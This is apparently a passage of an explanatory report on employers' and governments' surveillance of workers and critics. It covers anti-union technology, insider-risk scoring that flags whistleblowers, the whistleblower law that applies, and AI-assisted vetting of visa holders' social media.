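Reiber and colleagues looked for repeated methods in the campaigns at Amazon, Starbucks and Boston University. They sorted employers' uses of technology into four tactics. Surveillance means watching workers or inferring things about them. Spacing means keeping them from communicating, for example by moving them to different stores. Screaming is their term for flooding workers with anti-union messages through apps and email they need for work. Scabbing means using technology to replace the labor of union members or strikers. They counted the following instances in their 142 documents:

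| Tactic | Amazon | Starbucks | Boston University | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 16 | 10 | 7 | 33 |
| Spacing | 12 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Screaming | 10 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Scabbing | 9 | 5 | 5 | 19 |
| Documents reviewed | 58 | 54 | 30 | 142 |

All four tactics turned up in all three campaigns, but these numbers don't measure how often employers use each one. The researchers chose campaigns in which reporters had already found technology playing a large part, and they dropped Amazon and Starbucks documents that only repeated known stories. The study also leaves out employers' accounts and relies partly on documents that were written by or quote its lead author, Reiber, who took part in the Boston University campaign. The researchers acknowledge this reliance as a possible bias.

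The quality of the evidence varies. Labor board documents showed that Starbucks's media relations department tracked likes, shares and comments on union-related posts. But the researchers found no reports of constant electronic monitoring inside Starbucks stores, and one news article suggested that the lack of such monitoring had helped the organizers. Much of the evidence that Amazon kept workers apart comes from workers themselves. One said that managers used the company's surveillance system to "spread the workers out" so that they could not talk. Amazon had introduced cameras to enforce distancing during the pandemic, so it is difficult to tell from a worker's account alone why a manager moved someone.

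Wiggin's study of the campaign at Amazon's Bessemer warehouse describes anti-union notifications that arrived on workers' phones in the middle of the night, through the app they needed for their jobs. It also describes an automated human resources system that denied workers accommodations they needed. Amazon later switched to human review, which Reiber and colleagues say reduced workers' incentive to unionize. According to Steffens, Wiggin found that Amazon monitored more than 43 Facebook groups, most of them private, and sorted posts about complaints and planned strikes for possible investigation. Wiggin works with LaborLab, a watchdog group that opposes anti-union consultants.

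Workers at Bessemer voted against the union by 1,798 to 738 in 2021 and rejected it again in 2022, though the results remain in dispute. Many tactics were in use at once, so the results can't show how much the monitoring contributed.

### Penalties and their disputed causes

The clearest link between a data system and pay comes from Boston University. When graduate workers went on strike, the university required those still working to confirm this each week in an online form in order to be paid. This gave it a record of who was on strike in each department. Reiber and colleagues report that the university once emailed out the names of people who had not completed the form. The form made no predictions, and an employer needs some way to avoid paying for work that nobody did. But the form also created a list of likely strikers, and anyone who worked but forgot to fill it in risked losing pay.

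In other cases the penalty is certain but the reason is disputed. Amazon dismissed Christian Smalls, who led a 2020 strike at its Staten Island warehouse. The company told Computer Weekly that it did so because Smalls endangered others by ignoring distancing rules and an instruction to stay home, not because of the protest. Citing the labor board, Reiber and colleagues say that Starbucks closed 23 stores to counter organizing, which the company denies. Neither company would have needed a secret score, since the strike and the union campaigns were public.

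The newest cases are still allegations. Workers dismissed by the game developer Rockstar accuse it of infiltrating private online groups to monitor their union campaign, and Frerick and colleagues list the case as at trial in 2026. They also list a union's charge that the New York Times secretly used AI to monitor union members' performance. The evidence is firmer for the clothing chain H&M, which was fined in 2020 over personal information it had collected about staff at a service center. Managers used that information in employment decisions, but the case wasn't about organizing.

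### How common surveillance is

The best-known figures come from Kate Bronfenbrenner, a labor researcher at Cornell University. Frerick and colleagues report them as a rise in surveillance from 14% of union elections in 1999 to 32% in 2021, or 36% where the employer campaigned against the union. However, 1999 is the first year of the earlier survey period and 2021 is the last year of the later one. The earlier survey, published by the Economic Policy Institute (2009), covered 562 campaigns from a random sample of 1,004 elections held between 1999 and 2003. *Testimony before the United States House Committee on Education and Labor* (Bronfenbrenner, 2022) gives preliminary results from the later survey, which covered the lead organizers of 286 campaigns from 2016 to mid-2021, or 47% of those with contact details.

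With samples of this size, chance alone would move the earlier figure by about 3 percentage points and the later one by about 5, so the increase is too large to be a sampling accident. A greater readiness to complain among organizers doesn't easily explain it either, because they reported several other tactics less often. Compulsory anti-union meetings fell from 89% of elections to 75%, and threats to close all or part of a workplace fell from 57% to 39%. Still, the figures cover only what union organizers noticed, so they would exclude a hidden score and might include a manager's ordinary security camera. Frerick and colleagues call the surveillance electronic in one passage and just surveillance in another, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in software.

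Formal complaints are less common. Employers were charged with coercive action or surveillance in 13.9% of union election campaigns, according to Economic Policy Institute data in Labor Tribune's *U.S. employers charged with violating federal labor law*. That figure counts accusations, whether or not they were upheld, and includes conduct other than surveillance, but it omits monitoring that workers never discovered.

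Monitoring for any purpose is far more widespread. More than two-thirds of US workers experience at least one form of electronic monitoring, according to research by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez that Frerick and colleagues cite. Steffens reports that nearly three-quarters of employers say they use tracking tools, and 59% say they watch employees' screens in real time. The employer figures come from a survey by ExpressVPN, which sells privacy software and benefits from concern about surveillance. Neither source measures how often employers use the records against organizers.

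Spending on union avoidance is also weak evidence of how employers use worker data. *U.S. employers spend more than $1.5 billion annually on union avoidance* (Poydock, Wiggin and McNicholas, 2026) estimates that employers spend $1.7 billion a year on consultants and law firms. It puts consultants' anti-union campaigns at $442 million. For law firms, it estimates the labor-practice revenue of six large firms at $282 million, then scales that up to $1.48 billion because those firms handled 19.1% of labor board cases. It reduces the combined total to allow for overlap. The result depends heavily on the assumption that half of the revenue from lawyers in these practices came from labor law. If the true share were a quarter, the law firm figure would fall to about $740 million.

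Disclosures give firmer spending figures for some companies, including $26.6 million for Amazon in 2025. In response, Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had invested more than $1 billion a year in higher pay and lower health care costs for US warehouse and transport staff. Many employers, however, never file the required disclosure reports. Poydock and colleagues also leave out spending on "employee engagement" programs designed to detect and prevent organizing, a category that would include much of the survey software.

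## Why do insider-risk tools flag whistleblowers, and does the law protect them?

Insider-risk tools are programs that monitor staff for signs of theft, leaks or sabotage. They tend to flag whistleblowers because people who collect evidence of wrongdoing do many of the same things as people who steal data. Both open files they don't normally use, copy some of them and contact outsiders. Most whistleblower laws protect people best once they have made a report and their employer knows about it. A tool can flag them weeks earlier, and the manager who acts on the flag may never learn what caused it.

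### How the software builds a score

Suppose the hospital clerk in the earlier example, who notices bills for tests nobody ran, works for a large chain. Before reporting this, the clerk wants to know whether it is one doctor's mistake or happens everywhere. The company's insider-risk tool has a baseline, or record of the clerk's normal behavior. Such baselines can include login habits, file access and patterns of communication, according to *Recommendations when Using AI in Insider Risk Management* (2025) by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US association of security agencies, contractors and researchers. The clerk usually opens about 40 bills a day from two departments but this week opens 150 a day from nine, far outside the baseline.

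The tool also compares the clerk with other people in the same job, so an audit that raised everyone's numbers wouldn't trigger an alert. But someone checking a suspicion alone stands out, as do the first organizers in a department.

Many programs add context from human resources, such as a complaint, a bad review or a resignation. In January 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) advised operators of critical infrastructure to combine physical security, cybersecurity and awareness of personnel, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Such data fusion has a sensible purpose, since a large download is more suspicious if the employee resigned yesterday to join a competitor. Some tools also use sentiment analysis, which estimates a writer's mood from their words. INSA suggests using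 it on internal messages to find early signs of disengagement or an intent to cause harm.

In a simple version of such a tool, each element adds points, and a total of 70 triggers an alert. The clerk gets 35 points for the unusual number of bills, 15 for differing from colleagues, 10 for angrier messages, and 15 for complaining about the bills to a supervisor last month. The total is 75, but without the complaint it would have been 60 and there would have been no alert. The complaint may have been a protected disclosure, because many whistleblower laws cover reports to a supervisor.

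An analyst might respond to the alert by reading the clerk's email. The software might also restrict the clerk's access immediately, which INSA lists among the possible uses of AI. This would limit the damage if the clerk were a thief, but it would cut a whistleblower off from the evidence before anyone outside the company had seen it.

### The signals that security guides recommend

INSA names most of the signals in the table below. Copying files and contact with outsiders are also standard concerns in security programs.

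| Signal | What security staff fear | How someone preparing a lawful disclosure produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Grievance or anger | Sabotage or a leak in revenge | Objects to misconduct, often to a supervisor first |
| Unusual file access | A search for valuable data | Checks how far the misconduct extends |
| Copying or downloading | Theft | Keeps evidence that someone else might delete |
| Contact with outsiders | A sale to a competitor or foreign government | Writes to a regulator, a lawyer or a member of Congress |
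| Logins at odd hours | An attempt to avoid being seen | Works on the report after colleagues have left |
| Falling productivity | Disengagement before a resignation or an attack | Spends time on the report, or no longer trusts management |

Anger is the most troubling item on the list, because it so often leads people to report wrongdoing. INSA describes a category of "angry employees" who may "lash out or leak data in protest", without distinguishing an illegal leak from a lawful report. It proposes the fairly mild response of talking to these employees early or involving human resources, and it says employers shouldn't treat every disengaged employee as a threat. But it also wants employers to notice every pattern of disengagement and evaluate it as a risk, which they can do only by monitoring the mood of the entire workforce.

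Some employers must do this kind of monitoring. Defense contractors that handle classified information must run a program that gathers, combines and reports relevant indicators of insider threats, under guidance in *Insider Threat* (2026) from DCSA, the US defense agency that oversees them. Their employees with security clearances must also report adverse information that could affect a colleague's access to classified information.

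Federal agencies have had similar duties since 2011, when President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 after a soldier gave hundreds of thousands of classified documents to WikiLeaks. The *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) from NITTF, the federal task force on insider threats, says agencies' programs must cover classified information in all its forms, not just on computer networks, as well as the activities of people with physical access to it. Under the order, these programs must not try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. But a tool that looks only for unusual copying can comply with that rule and still flag whistleblowers.

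The recipient is the most useful clue for telling whistleblowers from data thieves, because a thief doesn't usually send stolen files to an inspector general, the official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. But a tool that can recognize the inspector general's address can also identify whistleblowers far more reliably. Whether that helps them depends on what the tool does with a match, such as discarding the record or sending it to a manager.

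### How many whistleblowers the tool flags for each thief

Even a good insider-risk tool can flag more whistleblowers than thieves. In a hypothetical organization with 50,000 staff, ten people are planning theft or sabotage and 200 are preparing lawful disclosures. If the tool flags 80% of the would-be thieves and saboteurs, 40% of the whistleblowers and 1% of everyone else, it will flag eight people planning theft or sabotage and 80 whistleblowers.

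| Group | Staff | Share flagged | People flagged | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning theft or sabotage | 10 | 80% | 8 | 1.4% |
| Preparing lawful disclosures | 200 | 40% | 80 | 13.7% |
| Everyone else | 49,790 | 1% | about 498 | 85% |

The tool flags about 586 people, of whom eight are real threats. It also flags ten whistleblowers for each threat, even though a whistleblower is only half as likely to be flagged as a thief. The cause is the base rate, which is how common each group is before anyone runs the tool. The calculation is:

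whistleblowers flagged per threat = (200 × 40%) / (10 × 80%) = 10

Flagging fewer ordinary staff by mistake doesn't change this ratio. Suppose the vendor improves the tool to flag only 0.1% of them, or about 50 people. The list shrinks to 138, and real threats rise to almost 6% of it. The organization would rightly consider this a much better tool, but 58% of the people it flags would be whistleblowers preparing lawful reports.

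Human review might have a similar effect. Suppose analysts review the original 586 flags and clear 95% of the ordinary staff after learning that they had a new project or a new boss. They clear only half of the whistleblowers, who really did copy files and can't safely explain why, and none of the thieves. About 73 people remain under suspicion: 8 thieves, 40 whistleblowers and 25 others. INSA recommends human review as a protection against misreading behavior. It does help, but least for people who have a reason to keep quiet.

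The result depends on the invented numbers. If only 20 people were preparing disclosures, the tool would flag as many whistleblowers as thieves. A tool that distinguished the two groups better would also flag fewer whistleblowers for each thief. Organizations can't easily measure either number, because nobody records who is thinking of reporting their employer.

### The case for monitoring

The same example shows why security staff want these tools. If they picked 586 employees at random, they would expect to find about 0.12 of the ten real threats. The tool finds eight, about 68 times as many. One of those eight might sell the medical records of a million patients or reveal an informant's name. Preventing that could justify examining 586 people briefly and in confidence.

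Insider threats are real. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) warns that people with access to critical resources are among the main targets of foreign adversaries. It encourages infrastructure operators to run programs focused on human behavior, because technical defenses do little against someone who already has a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that when CISA updated its general guide in September 2026, a CISA official said such programs could prevent violence and save lives as well as protect data. The new edition also has advice on remote work and on employees who leave on bad terms.

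INSA cites a survey in which 83% of organizations had experienced at least one insider attack in the past year. Because the survey counted organizations, a company can't use that figure to estimate how many of its own 50,000 staff are dangerous. INSA's evidence about angry employees includes the 2025 case of a Defense Intelligence Agency employee accused of trying to share classified information out of anger at President Trump. Prosecutors said the employee had offered the information to a foreign government, and no whistleblower law protects doing that. The case supports watching for attempts to pass on secrets, and perhaps for anger among people who handle them, but it is much weaker support for scoring the mood of staff in a hospital's billing office.

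The argument for monitoring is strongest when a flag leads only to a discreet check by someone outside the employee's chain of command. It weakens as the consequences of a flag grow, because 578 of the 586 people flagged weren't planning any harm.

### Monitoring inside federal agencies

Software installed to investigate leaks can also record lawful disclosures, as a case at the US Food and Drug Administration shows. In 2010 the agency put monitoring software on the computers of five scientists who had complained that it was approving unsafe medical devices. It suspected them of leaking manufacturers' confidential information, and did not use a risk score to select them. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the software recorded their keystrokes, took images of their screens and collected messages they had written to members of Congress, lawyers and journalists. The agency replied that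 it had monitored only these five people, to find out whether they had improperly disclosed confidential information, and had not blocked their messages.

In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described AI monitoring for political disloyalty at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, was the cost-cutting team led by Elon Musk. Two anonymous sources said Trump appointees had told EPA managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor communications, including Microsoft Teams chats. According to these sources, the team was looking for language hostile to Trump or Musk and for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source said, "We have been told they are looking for anti-Trump or anti-Musk language."

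This is good evidence that officials told managers about such monitoring, but weaker evidence that the monitoring took place. The sources were repeating what appointees had said, and the appointees might have exaggerated to frighten staff. Reuters could not independently confirm that anyone was using the AI. It spoke to nearly 20 people for the article, but most of that reporting concerned other parts of DOGE's work. The White House, DOGE and Musk did not respond to its questions.

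After publication, the EPA said it was "looking at AI to better optimize agency functions" but was not using AI as it made personnel decisions with DOGE. In that statement, the EPA didn't directly address whether it was monitoring workers. The statement would still be true if a system searched messages for hostile language and passed the results to managers who made every personnel decision themselves.

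A few weeks later the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) requested records from the EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and DOGE under the Freedom of Information Act to learn who was carrying out the alleged monitoring and with what systems. EPIC (2025) called the alleged monitoring an apparent loyalty test and said The Guardian had reported similar surveillance at Veterans Affairs. The records could show whether the monitoring happened, but the request itself is not evidence that it did.

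In July 2025, the EPA placed about 140 employees on leave after they signed a public letter criticizing its leadership. They had signed their names, so the agency did not need AI to identify them.

Software that searches for hostility to a leader could also flag whistleblowers. Suppose an EPA chemist writes to a colleague that a Trump appointee has ordered the deletion of pollution readings. Software that looks for criticism of the administration might flag the message as disloyal, though it describes what may be a crime. If the chemist wrote only that the president was a fool, that would be political speech, and no whistleblower law would cover it.

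### A claimed product for predicting whistleblowers

One unverified claim is that HireRight, a background-check company, built a product to predict which job applicants would become whistleblowers. The closest documented product is a search of applicants' social media, which HireRight offered from 2020 through a partnership with Fama. HireRight said in its announcement that the software examined only public information and looked only for behavior that the employer had defined as relevant to the job.

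An employer could misuse such a search by defining criticism of past employers as a risk. The report might then flag a nurse who had posted about unsafe staffing at a previous hospital. But the search would only find what the nurse had already written, whereas the claim is about predicting future conduct. HireRight says in its *Facts for AI Models* (2026) that it provides screening data and does not make hiring decisions.

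The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-06* (2024), guidance that the agency withdrew in 2025, said employers used scores to predict worker behavior, including possible union organizing and the likelihood of quitting. These examples make a score for predicting whistleblowing plausible, but they don't show that HireRight or anyone else sold one.

### What a whistleblower has to prove

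If the clerk's hospital chain is publicly traded and the false bills inflate the profits it reports to investors, the clerk could rely on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron. It protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a federal agency, a member of Congress or their own supervisor.

A clerk who loses a job has to show that the clerk engaged in protected activity, that the employer knew or suspected this, that the employer took an unfavorable action, and that the protected activity was a contributing factor in that action. The employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the protected activity. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* explains that the employee needs a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more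 likely true than not, while the employer has to meet the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence.

The Swiss bank UBS dismissed Trevor Murray, a research strategist, soon after he told a supervisor that traders were pressing for research that favored their business. A jury found for Murray, but an appeals court set the verdict aside because the judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a whistleblower must prove that protected activity contributed to the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted out of hostility.

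According to JD Supra, it makes no difference whether UBS dismissed Murray for complaining or because it thought he would be happier in a job without securities regulations. A manager who likes the clerk and is only acting on a score of 75 can therefore still break the law. Labor law, by contrast, usually requires proof of the employer's motive.

Murray nevertheless lost his verdict again on appeal. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, considered whether this instruction let jurors rely on the kind of thing that generally leads to dismissal, without finding that it had affected Murray's. The court found the instruction too loose. A contributing factor "must actually cause or help cause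 the termination decision", Judge Michael Park wrote, according to Insurance Journal (2025). UBS therefore did not have to pay the $903,300 verdict or $1.77 million in legal bills.

Murray's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to intervene, saying in the *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other appeals courts had adopted the broader definition the Second Circuit rejected. In its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), UBS responded by quoting the Supreme Court's 2024 opinion, which described a contributing factor as having "a share in bringing about" the action. On November 24, 2025, the Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025). The stricter reading therefore still applies in the Second Circuit, which includes Wall Street.

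### Whether a penalty based on a score qualifies

Protected activity is easy to show if the clerk has complained to a supervisor about the bills. It is harder if the clerk has only opened and copied files, because Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who provide information or assist an investigation. The aviation safety law from which Sarbanes-Oxley takes its burdens of proof also covers someone who is "about to provide" information, if the employer knows it. The clerk might also use the False Claims Act, which protects lawful efforts to stop fraud against the government. Those efforts can include collecting evidence, but many courts require stronger proof under that Act that the protected activity caused the retaliation.

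It is harder to prove that the employer knew about the whistleblowing. Suppose the supervisor recorded the clerk's complaint in a personnel file, software turned it into 15 points, and a security manager who saw only the total dismissed the clerk. The manager didn't know about the complaint, even though the company had a record of it. Courts sometimes attribute an employee's knowledge to the decision-maker if that employee influenced the decision, so the clerk could argue that the supervisor did so through the file entry. US Labor Department rules accept suspicion as well as knowledge, so a label such as "possible leak to regulator" beside the score would also help the clerk. If the clerk had told nobody at the company and the screen showed only a number, the clerk would struggle to prove that anyone there suspected a disclosure.

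Dismissal and demotion clearly count as unfavorable actions. Whether extra monitoring or the loss of access to some files counts is less certain and may depend on how much it affects the job. A flag can do harm even without a formal penalty if it reveals who the whistleblower is. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the oil services company Halliburton had retaliated against an accountant by telling his colleagues that he had reported it to regulators. The colleagues then began to avoid him. An employer that circulated an alert naming the clerk as the likely source of a complaint might face a similar claim.

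Causation can be easier to test with software than with a manager's memory, if the employer has kept the inputs and will hand them over. In the clerk's case, removing the 15 points for the complaint lowers the score from 75 to 60, below the threshold, so the complaint helped cause the alert. If the company dismissed the clerk because of the alert, the complaint probably satisfies even the Second Circuit's test.

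Suppose instead that the clerk had opened more files and scored 95. Without the complaint, the score would have been 80, still above the threshold. Under the broader definition, the clerk could argue that the complaint tended to affect the decision because it raised the score. In the Second Circuit, the employer could reply that the complaint made no difference because the company would have received the alert anyway. That reply would be weaker if the manager took a 95 more seriously than an 80.

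The employer's final defense might be that it investigates or dismisses everyone who scores above 70. That consistency isn't enough if the score includes points for protected activity, because the employer has to show what it would have done without that activity. Stronger evidence would be that it had dismissed other people who copied the same kind of files but hadn't complained. Courts often consider whether a whistleblower took only documents that the report reasonably needed, so a clerk who copied 60 suspicious bills is in a much stronger position than one who copied the entire patient database.

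### Interference without a penalty

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, can apply before anyone loses a job. It forbids any action to impede a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible securities violation. In the first case under the rule, in 2015, the engineering company KBR agreed to pay $130,000 because it had required witnesses in internal investigations to sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC did not know of anyone whom the statement had stopped from contacting it.

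A company that used its insider-risk tool to block emails to the SEC would probably break this rule, and so would a manager who warned a flagged employee not to write to the agency. It is less clear whether merely recording such emails impedes anyone. Employees can still send them, though perhaps fewer will if they know the company is watching. The rule also covers only securities matters, and enforcement is generally up to the SEC, so the clerk can't count on being able to sue under it.

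### Protection for federal employees

The Whistleblower Protection Act covers most federal civilian employees. It protects disclosures that an employee reasonably believes show a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of money, an abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An EPA chemist who reports deleted pollution readings would have a good argument for protection.

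The Act also uses the contributing-factor test, which employees can meet by showing that the official who penalized them knew of the disclosure and acted soon enough afterwards for a reasonable person to see a connection. The agency must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted anyway. Again, an official who saw only a score could deny knowing of the disclosure. But the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears these cases, has protected employees whom an agency wrongly believed to be whistleblowers. If a tool labeled someone a likely whistleblower and an official acted on that label, the employee might have a claim without having disclosed anything.

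These protections are weaker where a job depends on a security clearance. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan*, the Board generally can't review the reasons for revoking a clearance. Other rules forbid agencies to revoke one in retaliation for a lawful disclosure, but employees usually have to pursue complaints of retaliation through inspectors general and internal appeals. The people the government monitors most closely therefore have some of the least independent review when a flag leads to the loss of their jobs.

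### The European rule on the burden of proof

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive addresses the problem of unexplained decisions more directly. It covers reports about breaches of EU law in listed fields such as public procurement, financial services and product safety, and member states can extend it to other fields. A worker only has to show that they made a report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal or a negative review. Courts must then presume that the employer retaliated, unless the employer proves that it had properly justified grounds.

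Under this rule, a worker doesn't have to reconstruct how the software calculated a score. An employer that can't explain the score will struggle to overcome the presumption. The Directive also shields people from liability for obtaining the information they report, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. This gives some protection to an employee who copied documents, but not to one who broke into a colleague's account.

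However, the presumption applies only after an employee has made a report. If the tool flags someone who is still gathering evidence, that person may have to rely on national employment law. Sarbanes-Oxley leaves the same gap, because it also mainly protects the disclosure and not the earlier preparation that the software can flag.

### The proposed law for AI whistleblowers

Workers in the United States who report dangers from AI itself have particular difficulty because many of the risks they worry about are not illegal. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, note that the Whistleblower Protection Act covers dangers to the public but only for government employees. Laws for private workers usually protect reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. California's 2025 AI safety law protects safety disclosures only if the risk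 is catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues describe as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed eligibility for protection, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate referred it to its labor committee. The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from it. It would also protect reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal advanced AI. It would offer successful claimants reinstatement and double back pay, and prevent employers from using contracts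 to waive these rights.

It was still a proposal in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest of the federal plans. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. By September 18 the House had passed its version of that bill, but the Senate had failed to bring its own to the floor, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group. POGO said the Senate might therefore negotiate from its committee's text alone. In that case, a floor amendment would enter the final law only if the negotiators added it.

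The bill would adopt the burdens of proof that Murray and UBS disputed, so it would leave unresolved what counts as a contributing factor. It would also protect people who provide information, but it doesn't clearly cover those who are still collecting it. The billing clerk would gain little, because false hospital bills may have nothing to do with AI. But an engineer would have a good case for protection if they told the Labor Department that the hospital was using its insider-risk tool to find and dismiss whistleblowers, because the bill covers violations of federal law committed in the use of AI.

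## How do governments profile critics, and can those people sue?

Governments profile critics mostly by searching what people say in public and linking it to other records, such as visa files, license-plate sightings and photographs of faces. In the United States, these people can sue, but a federal court will hear the case only if they show that the surveillance has injured them or soon will. The injury is obvious when officials revoke a student's visa over an essay, but much harder to show when a student deletes an essay to avoid losing a visa, even though fear has already suppressed the student's speech.

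### Social media checks on visa holders

In October 2025 the United Auto Workers and two other unions, representing communications workers and teachers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Bloomberg Government's *Unions Sue Over Trump Targeting Visa Holders’ Online Speech* (2025) reports that they accused the government of monitoring noncitizens' posts, partly with AI, and using immigration enforcement against people whose views it dislikes. Lawyers from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, represent the unions. The unions' fullest account is United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026). It presents one side's case, but much of it rests on government cables, purchase records and officials' sworn testimony, which deserve more weight than the unions' conclusions.

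According to the complaint, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a part of DHS, set up a team of analysts in early 2025 to look into campus protesters. Managers gave the team thousands of names. Peter Hatch, an ICE intelligence official, testified in a related case that most of the names came from Canary Mission, a private website that profiles people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. The analysts searched posts, articles and other public sources and wrote reports on some of those named. If a report went to the State Department, officials there could revoke the person's visa, or Secretary of State Marco Rubio could declare that the person's presence might seriously harm US foreign policy. Either decision allowed ICE to arrest the person and start deportation.

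The report on Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student at Tufts University, cited an opinion article she had written with three others for the student newspaper. The article criticized the university's response to student resolutions about Israel and the Palestinians. A State Department official noted in a memo that DHS had supplied no evidence of antisemitic activity or of public support for a terrorist organization. The State Department revoked her visa anyway, and masked agents arrested her on the street in March 2025. The report on Badar Khan Suri, a Georgetown University scholar, concluded that he "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". DHS said publicly that he had spread Hamas propaganda.

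The checks then spread to many more people. In June 2025 the State Department told all applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public, and in December it extended this to applicants for H-1B visas, which go to skilled workers. In August it said that all 55 million people with US visas were subject to continuous vetting. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the DHS agency that handles green cards and citizenship, plans to ask about 3.5 million people a year, including some US citizens who sponsor relatives, for every social media name they have used in the past five years. So far the agency has reported far fewer checks, with 12,502 for "anti-American ideologies" completed in fiscal year 2025.

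Officials can also hold a visa applicant's online silence against them. Under a May 2025 cable about visas for Harvard, consular officers were to consider whether private accounts, or no online presence at all, might be signs of evasiveness. This makes privacy a proxy for hostile views. A student who has never discussed politics online and locked an account because of a former partner would look much like one hiding something.

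It is unclear which opinions are forbidden. John Armstrong, a senior State Department official, testified that support for terrorism could include calling Israel an apartheid state or calling for an arms embargo against it. He could not remember any concrete guidance on what counted as antisemitism. The United Auto Workers also cites a newspaper report that training materials from March 2026 told officers deciding green card applications to treat a history of supporting "anti-American views" as "overwhelmingly negative". One example was a map of Israel with the country's name crossed out and replaced by "Palestine".

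### Which parts are automated

State Department officials told the news site Axios in March 2025 that the program, called "Catch and Revoke", included AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. The government has not explained how those reviews work. Rubio declined to say how officials identified people, "because obviously we're looking for more people". The best available clues are the federal contracts and vendors' product descriptions that the unions collected in their complaint.

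| Product | Agencies with contracts, past or current | Described capability |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet (ShadowDragon) | State Department, ICE | Searches more than 100 social networking sites |
| ONYX (Fivecast) | ICE and other parts of DHS | Tracks changes in sentiment and emotion; detects phrases and images and rates a person's "risk" |
| Babel X (Babel Street) | State Department, DHS | Keeps searching for new material about a person after the first search |
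| Tangles (Penlink) | ICE | Tries to identify faces, estimates the sentiment of posts, puts accounts on a watch list |
| Zignal Labs | ICE | Analyzes more than 8 billion posts a day |

These contracts prove that the agencies bought access to the tools, but not that they used a particular tool to find a particular critic. The complaint alleges only that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies. A product marketed as detecting emotion may only count angry words, in which case it would have trouble with sarcasm or with someone quoting an opponent.

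In the cases with the clearest penalties, a website supplied most of the original names and human analysts wrote the reports. AI may have helped with searches, or found other people whose cases never became public, but nobody has shown that a risk score led to Öztürk's arrest. Automation matters most in the broader reviews, because officials could not read millions of people's accounts by hand.

At that scale, a low base rate causes the same problem as with insider-risk tools. Suppose that 300 of 1.5 million foreign students had made real threats or offered help to terrorists. A tool that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 270 real cases and about 15,000 other students. Those wrongly flagged would probably include many who had discussed the same wars and groups without endorsing violence, and an official who regards strong criticism of Israel as support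 for terrorism could not be relied on to clear them.

### What a judge found after a trial

A federal court in Massachusetts has already heard evidence on part of this account in another lawsuit, which the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) and the Middle East Studies Association brought over the arrests of students and scholars. Hatch, Armstrong and other officials testified at the trial, which Judge William Young held in July 2025. Noncitizen academics described giving up travel, protests or writing because of the arrests.

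In *AAUP v. Rubio*, decided on September 30, 2025, Judge Young ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment. He found that Rubio and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had targeted a few people for speaking out "with the goal of tamping down pro-Palestinian student protests", as quoted in the unions' complaint. He also held that noncitizens who are lawfully in the country have the same free speech rights as citizens. Young heard witnesses from both sides, so his findings are much stronger evidence of the government's motive than the unions' allegations. But the findings concern the arrests and related threats, and do not establish that AI scanned all student accounts or that the later vetting of 55 million people is unlawful.

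In January 2026 Young ordered a remedy for noncitizen members of the two associations. If the government changes a qualifying member's immigration status, a court must presume retaliation unless the government proves a legitimate reason. The EU's whistleblower rules shift the burden of proof similarly. The order is narrow and does not protect a student who belonged to neither association. The government appealed. Appeals courts usually defer to a trial judge's findings about what officials did, but they decide questions of law afresh, including how far the First Amendment limits deportation.

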